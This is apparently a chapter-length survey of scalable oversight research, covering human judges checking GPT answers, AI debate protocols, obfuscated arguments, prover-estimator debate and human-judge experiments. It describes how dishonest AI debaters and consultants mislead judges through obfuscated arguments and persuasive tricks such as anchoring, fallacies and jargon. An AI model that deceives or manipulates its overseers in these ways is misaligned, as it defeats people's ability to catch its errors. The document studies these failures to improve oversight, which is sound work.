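Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that participants probably could not answer themselves. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the researchers selected the questions so that the model was right on exactly three-quarters of them.

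In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Half of them saw the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Nobody could look anything up. Alone, people scored 55%, barely better than guessing. After the conversation, those who hadn't seen the arguments scored 69%, significantly worse than the 75% they would have got by copying the model. Those who had seen them scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's score.

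Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias*, the longer version of the paper, that reading both arguments did make people more accurate when the model was wrong. They found no matching loss when the model was right. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The arguments also made people move less towards the model's answer in general. Because the model was usually right, this made their stated probabilities less accurate overall.

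In the main experiment, people had far more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of the freelancers also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

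The group with the guiding questions got 73% right and the group without them got 74%. GPT-4 got 75% right, so after around 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had copied its answers. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them (90% and 88%) beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer made anyone less accurate, but their results suggest that it didn't help much.

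Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. One participant backed a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Someone who checks ten claims in a wrong answer may be reassured to find that nine are true, even though the tenth makes the answer wrong. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among the last 39 participants, who earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer.

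The guiding questions may have been poor. Experts reviewed the ones written for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of these guiding questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A better critic might have helped more. Expert judges might also have resisted the bias, and Recchia and colleagues say they can conclude little about scalable oversight in general from their results. Still, they knew of no published test in which a scalable oversight method had helped human judges more than showing them a leading model's preferred answer and its argument for it.

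### Showing the evidence without the verdict

An AI assistant can raise people's average accuracy and still make them less accurate on the cases it gets wrong, because they trust it too much. They can also trust it too little and reject its correct conclusions. Sophie Bridgers, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained both problems in a talk, *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024). If the AI's conclusion is what misleads people, a developer could hide it and show only the evidence. Google DeepMind later tested this on fact-checking.

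In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared an AI fact-checker with people on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual people on 75.1%. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and treated the level of agreement between runs as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Using a majority vote of people for these sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

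Separate groups then judged the difficult sentences while seeing different parts of the fact-checker's report. People with no help got 69.3% right. Those who saw only its search results and quotations got 73.3%, the only significant improvement among the nine kinds of help. This evidence helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the verdict was right, but made them less accurate than unaided judges when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

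Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with the quotations and a majority vote on the difficult sentences. This was higher than the AI's accuracy alone, but the researchers chose the 62% cut-off partly because it worked well on these same sentences. The scoring also counted "can't confidently assess" as an error, so some of the improvement may have come from people who now felt able to answer.

In a later round, the quotations no longer gave people a measurable advantage on the difficult sentences, and showing them the full report with its verdict and confidence made them worse. By then, people from the same pool had become much better at the task, and individuals working alone got 82.7% of all the sentences right. Even in the earlier round, the quotations had helped on sentences where unaided people already beat the AI, so the experiment doesn't show that people could improve on an AI that was better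 than them at every kind of sentence.

### When the judge knows nothing extra

A judge who knows nothing that the model doesn't can match its accuracy by accepting every answer. To do better, she has to overturn more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose there are two options per question, the model is right with probability *a*, and she overturns a share *t* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. Her accuracy is

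$$a(1-f) + (1-a)t$$

This is higher than *a* only if

$$\frac{t}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

To be more accurate than a model that is right 75% of the time, a judge must be more than three times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. In the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model was initially wrong. Their overall accuracy implies that they also overturned about 18% of the model's right answers. They were therefore only about twice as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, and ended up less accurate than the model. The ratio must exceed nine for a model that is right 90% of the time, and 99 for a model that is right 99% of the time.

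A human judge can help train a model even if she is less accurate than it is. If she rejects wrong answers twice as often as right ones, she still pushes the model in the right direction, but only until training makes the wrong answers more convincing. If she accepts everything, every answer earns the same reward and the model learns nothing. For people deciding whether to believe a particular answer, her verdict is less reliable than the model's own.

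In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or did both. Catching contradictions takes no outside knowledge, but it won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives people competently.

An AI critic's help is more durable when it points the judge to something she can check without trusting the model, such as a sentence in a story or an input that crashes a program. The critic can save her hours of searching for it. If she has no way to check a criticism, she has to trust the AI system about that too.

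## Debate between AI systems when the judge is reliable

When a judge has only an AI critic, no other system can dispute a flaw the critic invents. In debate, a second AI system answers the criticism, the critic attacks the answer, and the exchange continues until the disagreement comes down to something the judge can check. Even a judge who always judges that last point correctly can reach the wrong verdict, because the debaters may never lead her to the question that determines the right one.

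### The rules of the game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a debate in which two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. Each system chooses its own answer, so both may defend the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the system that said the most useful true things. Training rewards each system only for winning. After training, a user can take a system's opening answer and skip the debate.

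The paper's example is choosing a holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks, which the judge can check.

A full comparison would also cover the beaches, the prices and the weather in February. The debaters skip these because each raises only the objection it expects to win on. A debater that changes its answer loses. If Alice now switched to Hawaii, she would concede that Bali is better than Alaska.

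Counting problems show more exactly how debate narrows a disagreement. Suppose Alice says there are 82,026 prime numbers below 1,048,576, which is one too many. She must split this total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and she says 43,390 and 38,636. The judge checks that these add up. Since the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says it is the upper one. Alice then has to split that half, and so on. After 20 splits, a single number is left. It might be 1,048,575, which Alice must claim is prime, and the judge can see that it isn't because it ends in 5. The judge has done 20 additions and one easy check instead of testing a million numbers.

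Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues think this should be tested for each kind of question, and they ran one small test themselves. The judge was a neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two automated debaters, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit, then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when its opponent had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when any wrong answer from the judge counted as a win for the liar. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, so lying was harder than it would be in words.

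Some questions are too hard even for the debaters. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater that admits this, provided it can defend the admission. For example, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank, and to rebut her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. If judges accepted such admissions too easily, the debaters would learn to say that nobody can know anything.

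### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues asked how hard a question debate could settle if both systems played perfectly. They replaced the judge with a computer program that runs in *polynomial time*, which roughly means that doubling the length of the input multiplies the running time by no more than a fixed factor. Such a program can't search every possible course of a long game of Go, but it can follow one game and count the score at the end.

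In recursive reward modelling, each helper adds one layer of "there is" or "for every" to the questions a judge can settle. In debate, the number of layers can grow with the length of the question:

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2\, \forall x_3 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots)$$

Here *q* is the question and *H* is the judge's verdict after reading the statements. The formula means that Alice can make an opening statement, and then choose each further statement in response to Bob, so that the judge ends up saying yes whatever Bob replies.

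Questions of this form make up the class PSPACE, which contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Predicting a simulation after an astronomical number of steps is in PSPACE if each state fits in memory. Finding the winner of a perfectly played game of Go is also in PSPACE if the number of moves is limited. Answering such questions directly could take longer than the age of the universe, but the judge only has to follow one debate.

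The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The judge applies a fixed rule without ever making a mistake, and somebody has chosen a rule that suits the problem.
- Both debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best statement.
- Each debater cares only about winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss.
- The debate can have as many rounds as the problem requires, up to a polynomial number.

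Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They hope, based on the result, that a weak judge doesn't have to limit what AI systems can learn to do. But real debaters have limited computing power, and this turned out to be a serious problem.

### Errors that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob wins because he can count the primes in each half and say which of Alice's numbers is wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument in which its opponent can't tell which claim is wrong. They call these *obfuscated arguments*.

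Suppose Alice defends a false theorem with a proof of 1,000 lemmas (smaller results that the proof depends on), exactly one of which is false. Both debaters know the theorem is false, but neither knows which lemma is false. Bob can honestly say only that the proof contains a false lemma and that each lemma has a one-in-1,000 chance of being the false one. If he picks one at random for the judge to check, it will be true 99.9% of the time.

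Bob could know the theorem is false without being able to find the error. Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, but a fast test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no factors below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the factors, which is thought to be infeasible. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range until there are 1,000 such claims, each about a different part of it.

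The judge can't solve this with a stricter or more lenient rule. If she accepts every proof in which nobody can point to a false lemma, Alice almost always wins with her false theorem. If she rejects such proofs, a dishonest opponent can defeat a sound proof of 1,000 lemmas by saying that it must contain an error somewhere. The two debates look nearly identical to her, and checking a few lemmas hardly helps. If she starts out thinking that a proof is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false lemma, finding one true lemma lowers the probability of an error from 50% to 49.97%. After finding 500 true lemmas, she should still put it at 33%.

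A debater can build such an argument without knowing where the error is. To defend a false claim *F*, it picks a statement *A* that neither side can settle and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these assertions is false (the second if *A* is true, the first if *A* is false), but neither debater can tell which. Splitting each assertion again in a similar way gives four assertions, one of them false, and after ten rounds there are 1,024.

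Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool anyone for long, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried by debates between people about physics problems. In those debates, they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. Honest arguments about the same problems were also long and fragile. One had around 30 parts with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a detail to favour the honest side.

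Experts often know an answer from experience but can't easily turn that experience into steps a layperson could check. When they try, the argument may be so unlike their own thinking that their expertise doesn't help them find an error in it. An AI system could have the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters with limited computing power can be trusted only on questions whose arguments they could write out and check in full, a much smaller class than PSPACE. They think many important decisions fall outside it. They also expect the problem to affect iterated amplification, since a model can split a question into parts it can't answer.

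### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept this restriction and show how much human work debate can still save. One debater writes out its whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge one at a time. The other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The opponent can now find an error among 1,000 lemmas, because each lemma comes with a complete proof and the opponent can check them all.

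The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. For an argument of *T* steps, the honest debater needs computing time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, and it wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. When people's judgements are consistent, the number of judgements needed doesn't grow with *T*. If a model drafts a contract of several hundred pages, a person might have to read only the few sentences in dispute. The debaters predict what people would say about each step instead of asking them, and the proof assumes that these predictions are very accurate.

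Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judgements that vary from person to person. In their example, an AI system reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out studies with clear flaws in their methods. For one study, it predicts that 75% of people would see such a flaw. If the opponent disputes this, the organisers ask a group of people. The first system wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

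Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that if every judgement's probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* points. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so the method saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*, which is 1,000 for an argument of a million steps. Even if the number of judgements doesn't grow with *T*, the constants printed in the paper make it too large to be practical. With *K* equal to 1, the judge would need about 20 million verdicts on the disputed step.

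A drawback of writing everything out is that a model submitting a change to a large program would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. Ordinary debate avoids this by going into detail only where the debaters disagree. Writing everything out also can't confirm a model's correct conclusion if no argument of manageable length exists for it.

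### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting claims step by step but gave the two debaters different jobs. The *prover* defends an answer and breaks it into subclaims. The *estimator* doesn't have to find the error, only to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The main theorem in the first version of this work contained a mistake, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, corrected. In the corrected version, a debate goes as follows:

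1. The prover says whether a claim is true or false, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
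4. The rules compare what these probabilities imply about the original claim with the estimator's earlier number. If the two differ in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, it loses.
5. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true, and the rules compare the estimator's probability with her verdict.

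Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses, and later rounds count for more.

The false theorem with 1,000 lemmas shows why this helps. The protocol would reach the lemmas over several rounds, but we use a single round here for simplicity. The estimator reports that the theorem is false and that exactly one lemma is false, with each equally likely, so it gives every lemma a 99.9% chance of being true. These numbers are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 4. It then has to choose a lemma and say whether 99.9% is too high or too low. If it says "too low" about a lemma chosen at random, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other. Its average gain is exactly zero, so a dishonest prover no longer benefits from an error that neither side can find.

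But a dishonest estimator can give exactly the same numbers when the theorem and all 1,000 lemmas are true. The honest prover picks any lemma, the judge confirms it, and the prover gains only 0.001, although the estimator was completely wrong about the theorem. By spreading its doubt across many lemmas, the estimator can reject a sound proof with almost no penalty.

The protocol therefore needs arguments that survive a little doubt about each part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if the following holds at every split and for every ε. When each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, then

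$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A proof that needs all 1,000 lemmas has ρ = 1,000, since a 0.1% doubt about each is enough to overturn the theorem. An argument from three true pieces of evidence, any two of which would be enough, has ρ = 1.5. To make this conclusion fail 15% of the time, an estimator would have to put the probability of at least one piece at 90% or lower, and the prover could challenge such a large error. The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ is 4.

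The assumption excludes arguments that fail if any one part fails, such as most mathematical proofs and any long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. The protocol can run on them with a high ρ, but it does no better than checking parts at random. Suppose a debate has ten rounds, and each round splits a claim into three subclaims. If every subclaim is essential, training needs on the order of 3¹⁰ (59,049) debates to get a useful signal. If any two of the three are enough, it needs on the order of 1.5¹⁰ (about 58). Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for the rest.

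Dishonest provers don't benefit when an argument is unstable, because the estimator can still limit their reward. The drawback is that the protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument. Barnes, replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving, was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She pointed out that a judge could always have avoided being misled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty was accepting the honest arguments that look the same. On this view, the protocol's usefulness depends largely on how often true claims have stable arguments. Barnes thinks it plausible that the honest debaters in her physics experiments could have found stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

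The theorem also doesn't show how to train a good estimator. It proves that there is one that needs not too much more computation than the prover, but the proof constructs it by correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The two systems must also have similar abilities. Irving says in the same discussion that a prover much stronger than the estimator, or very different from it, could steer the debate in ways the estimator can't counter.

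### How much the judge has to read

A judge's time is usually the scarcest resource. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how little of a debate a judge can inspect and still reach the right verdict. Its measure, *Debate Query Complexity*, is the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect under rules that let the honest side always win. These bits are the ones and zeros that encode the question's data and everything the debaters write, and the full debate can be far longer than the part the judge inspects.

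Any computation on bits can be broken into tiny steps called gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂(*s*) bits if there are *s* gates. She then reads the two bits that went into the gate and the bit that Alice says came out. This gives the bound

$$\text{DQC} \le \log_2(s) + 3$$

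For a computation with about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits. Doubling the size of the computation adds just one more.

The same approach can shorten the judge's own work. In the original proposal, she reads the whole debate and applies her rule to it. The debaters can instead carry out the rule for her and argue about a single gate in the calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that she can judge any question in PSPACE by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the length of its data. The exact result covers a slightly larger class, PSPACE/poly, in which the judge also gets fixed advice for each length. She can't do much better, because if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the data, she needs to read at least log₂(*n*) bits to be able to reach every position that might matter.

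According to the paper, a problem with a million bits of data requires at least about 20 queries if every bit matters, however complex the problem is. Some problems may need more. If the judge's rule takes a trillion gates to carry out, the debate requires at most 43 queries. Both numbers are tiny compared with the length of the debate.

A judge who has only a few bits to inspect may still have a hard job. Of the 23 bits, 20 only say where to look, and the judge can easily check the other three because she knows exactly what a logic gate should do. Human judgement is useful on questions that have no such rule. An expert could need a week to decide whether a study has a serious flaw in its methods, even though the answer is one bit. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that Lemma 23.8 is false, Bob replies that it follows from Theorem 14.2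 by Definition 17.6, and the judge doesn't know what most of the words mean. The debaters have found the right line for her, but she would have to learn a good deal of mathematics to judge it.

The count also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty gate and obfuscated arguments never arise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many bits a judge would need if the debaters had realistic limits, and how the count would change if some steps required human judgement.

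## Debate in front of fallible human judges

The proofs about debate assume a judge who never makes a mistake. Researchers test how well people judge debates by taking questions with known answers, having one debater defend the right answer and another a wrong one, and counting how often a human judge picks the right side. The judge's accuracy is also the honest debater's win rate, so at 50% accuracy the dishonest debater wins just as often.

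Most of these experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and nobody replies. The adviser defends the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) calls this a worst-case version of RLHF. An ordinary AI assistant may be right more than half the time and isn't instructed to deceive when it is wrong, so consultancy is easier to beat than a good assistant.

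### Debates about a text the judge hasn't read

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues published the first results on debate, from two experiments with questions from QuALITY, the test about long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. Each side had one turn in one experiment and two in the other, and neither kind of debate made the judges more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes these as short debates without full access to the information. With a single turn, neither side can respond to the other, so the judge has to catch any false claim herself.

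Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to end the debate. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only what they wrote. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations, and the software highlighted the quotations to show the judge they were genuine. The judge gave her probability for each answer after every round, and each extra round slightly reduced her score. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debate team.

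Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The best possible score was probably about 92.5%, since some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. Debates were shorter than consultancies and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. *Writeup* describes an earlier series of trials that aimed for more than 90% accuracy, with judges taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

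The judges' mistakes show what an opponent contributes. Dishonest consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and an opponent could have quoted it. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in a quarter the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could rebut the other. Better debaters would miss important evidence less often, but they would presumably also be better at lying.

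Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 argued instead of people. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human debaters did and kept repeating quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, so an opponent had little to expose. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

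*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), published about three months later, reports a similar experiment in which GPT-4-Turbo argued better. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument and kept the best. Human judges benefited from these debates and were more accurate than AI judges under every protocol. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as the theory predicts if persuasion helps the honest side more.

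However, hiding a story is an imperfect way to imitate a lack of expertise. The judge is missing only facts, and a genuine quotation supplies them. Once she reads the sentence in which a character boards the ship, she understands it as well as the debaters do. A judge with no medical training who has to settle a dispute about surgery could read the textbook and still not know which passage matters, or whether it applies to this patient. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) attributes debate's success in these experiments to the evidence it gives the judge from the passage. Michael and colleagues also warn that their result may not hold for larger gaps in knowledge, or for gaps in reasoning or persuasive skill.

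The stories were also fictional, so the judges had no prior opinions to overcome. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject about which people have strong opinions, using 121 true and false claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. The researchers selected 68 judges from 650 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. In each session, a judge assessed a claim, spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then assessed the claim again. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

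Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Judges with mainstream views accounted for most of the difference. Their accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. Sceptical judges improved with both, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy, though debate's advantage for them could be due to chance.

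The consultants misled judges by talking them out of correct answers. Judges who started out right and then faced a wrong consultant ended with the right answer only 49% of the time. Across all sessions, judges agreed in the end with 84% of the consultants who were right and 63% of those who were wrong. If these verdicts were used as rewards, a model would be rewarded three quarters as often for defending wrong answers as for defending right ones. In the debates, the wrong side won only 30% of the time.

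This is a weaker test of stubborn beliefs than it looks, because the sceptics began only about two to four points less accurate than the others, so their general view of the pandemic had little influence on their answers. One of the claims was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, and someone who believes masks work could understandably get that wrong.

Carro and colleagues tied the specific questions more closely to the general belief. They picked ten developments in science and technology that few people know much about, including supersonic flight and mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). For each, they wrote a true and a false general view, then ten pairs of specific statements that fitted those views. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to believe that American policy in the 1970s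 focused on exploratory research rather than restricting an existing market.

The researchers also balanced the judges so that about half held the true general view and half the false one. If most judges had already known the truth, high accuracy afterwards wouldn't have shown that the debate helped, and there would have been few mistaken people to correct. If most had been wrong, almost any change of mind would have looked like progress. The even split let the researchers count how many people a debate corrected and how many it misled. Because of this balancing, the accuracy figures don't describe the general public, whose beliefs may be split differently.

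A total of 507 people took part in five experiments. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant saw only one debate or consultancy. The p-values below are corrected for the number of tests run.

| Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, single judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy, single judge | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
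| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, majority vote of a small group | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The gain for single judges is large, but it comes from only 92 people. The percentages fit 38 right answers before the debate and 53 after it. Despite the balancing, the debate group started well below 50% on the specific questions, while the consultancy group started just above it. If all 92 judges had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. Their final score isn't clearly better than chance, since a rough 95% interval runs from 47% to 68%. With groups of this size, their nine-point lead over the consultancy group at the end could also be luck.

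Rahman and colleagues' study, which had many more sessions, points the same way. It is therefore reasonable to believe that debate helps people with prior opinions and that a single adviser of uncertain honesty doesn't, though how much debate helps is much less certain.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit extends to related questions, because judges who read about one subtopic and then answered a question about another scored 58.4%. This would be important if true, since people cannot hold a debate about every question. But the 95% interval (49% to 67%) includes chance, and the difference between the two kinds of debate could be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other.

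Judges were right more often when they were confident. After a debate, judges in the single-judge and group experiments were right 61.3% of the time, and 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to 75.0% but kept only 27.6% of the verdicts. A developer could train on the confident verdicts alone, if enough data remained after discarding the rest. By contrast, in the experiments where people researched one AI system's answer, they grew more confident in it even when it was wrong.

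### Debaters who use persuasive tricks

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, told the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which nobody had done in the earlier experiments. Their debates were about short detective stories that the judges hadn't read. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had blamed most. Each side described the case, made its accusation and then rebutted the other.

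The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four techniques:

- making the argument longer;
- anchoring, which means getting the judge to hold on to whatever she heard first;
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options;
- professional-sounding jargon that adds nothing.

The other side's words stayed the same. The technique helped the accuser of the real culprit in half of the altered debates and the accuser of the innocent suspect in the other half. With four stories, this produced 4 original debates and 64 altered ones. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents if they named the real culprit.

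The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The side that spoke first won 67% of the time when the researchers had altered its argument and 50% when they had altered its opponent's. The 8.6-point shift is half of that gap, so it represents the gain over a debate in which neither side uses a technique.

No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The estimates were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, but only a fraction of the participants saw each technique, and the differences between the estimates could easily be due to chance. The longer arguments also contained an additional supporting reason, so a judge who found them more convincing wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

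Before showing the altered debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on six AI judges. They kept a debate only if at least one AI judge moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise, they wrote a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of techniques that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and typical jargon or padding may have less effect. The screening is still a fairly reasonable imitation of training, because reinforcement learning also keeps the arguments that win and discards the rest. But it would do so over far more attempts, using verdicts from the same judge the debaters were being trained to persuade.

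Judges named the real culprit 63% of the time when that suspect's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but it may come partly from the stories themselves, because the culprit's accuser always went first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. Averaging the two figures gives an overall accuracy of about 52%, which is hardly better than chance, on cases chosen to be misleading and even though an opponent could answer every claim.

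Some people resisted the techniques. The 88 participants who could say afterwards which side had used one agreed with that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might not help, because the people who did so unprompted may have been better at the task, but it would be easy to test.

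### Why the two results are compatible

The two 2026 studies have nearly opposite titles but measured different things. Carro and colleagues compared judges before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues compared debates in which one side used a technique with debates in which it didn't. They did not measure what judges would have thought without a debate. Debate can improve on people's own opinions and still leave them open to manipulation.

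Suppose judges pick the right side 58% of the time when both debaters argue plainly, and a technique raises its user's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points. The judges would then be right about 67% of the time if only the honest debater used it, but about 49% of the time if only the liar did, and in that case most of the benefit of the debate may be gone.

In training, both debaters would learn from the same judge, so neither would be the only one using a technique for long. If both used it, the effects might cancel out and leave the better argument ahead, but this is a guess because Liu and colleagues never altered both sides of a debate. The dangerous techniques are those that help a liar more than an honest debater, such as burying an awkward fact in a long answer. The 8.6-point average doesn't show which techniques these are because it combines both sides.

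This is one reason to look beyond accuracy in a fixed set of debates. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight method and proposes one based on the difference between agents' scores. For training, it matters how much more reward a debater gets by being honest than by being dishonest, after both sides have had every chance to learn what wins. Neither 2026 study trained its debaters, so neither could measure this difference.

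Both also used simple debates in which each side had three turns. UK AISI lists prover–estimator debate as untested with people. It also points out that recent human experiments have left out *cross-examination*, in which one side questions a frozen copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. Barnes and Christiano proposed this after debaters in their trials won by using ambiguous language, since a frozen copy can't adjust its meaning to suit what happened later. The protocol is hard to test with human debaters because they can't be frozen.

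### AI judges in the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068), and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other commercial models changed too little to rule out chance.

The paper's title refers to improvement, which a reader could easily mistake for accuracy. All the commercial models ended with accuracy far above the human judges' 57.6%. Their training data probably included the relevant facts, so they had less to learn from a debate.

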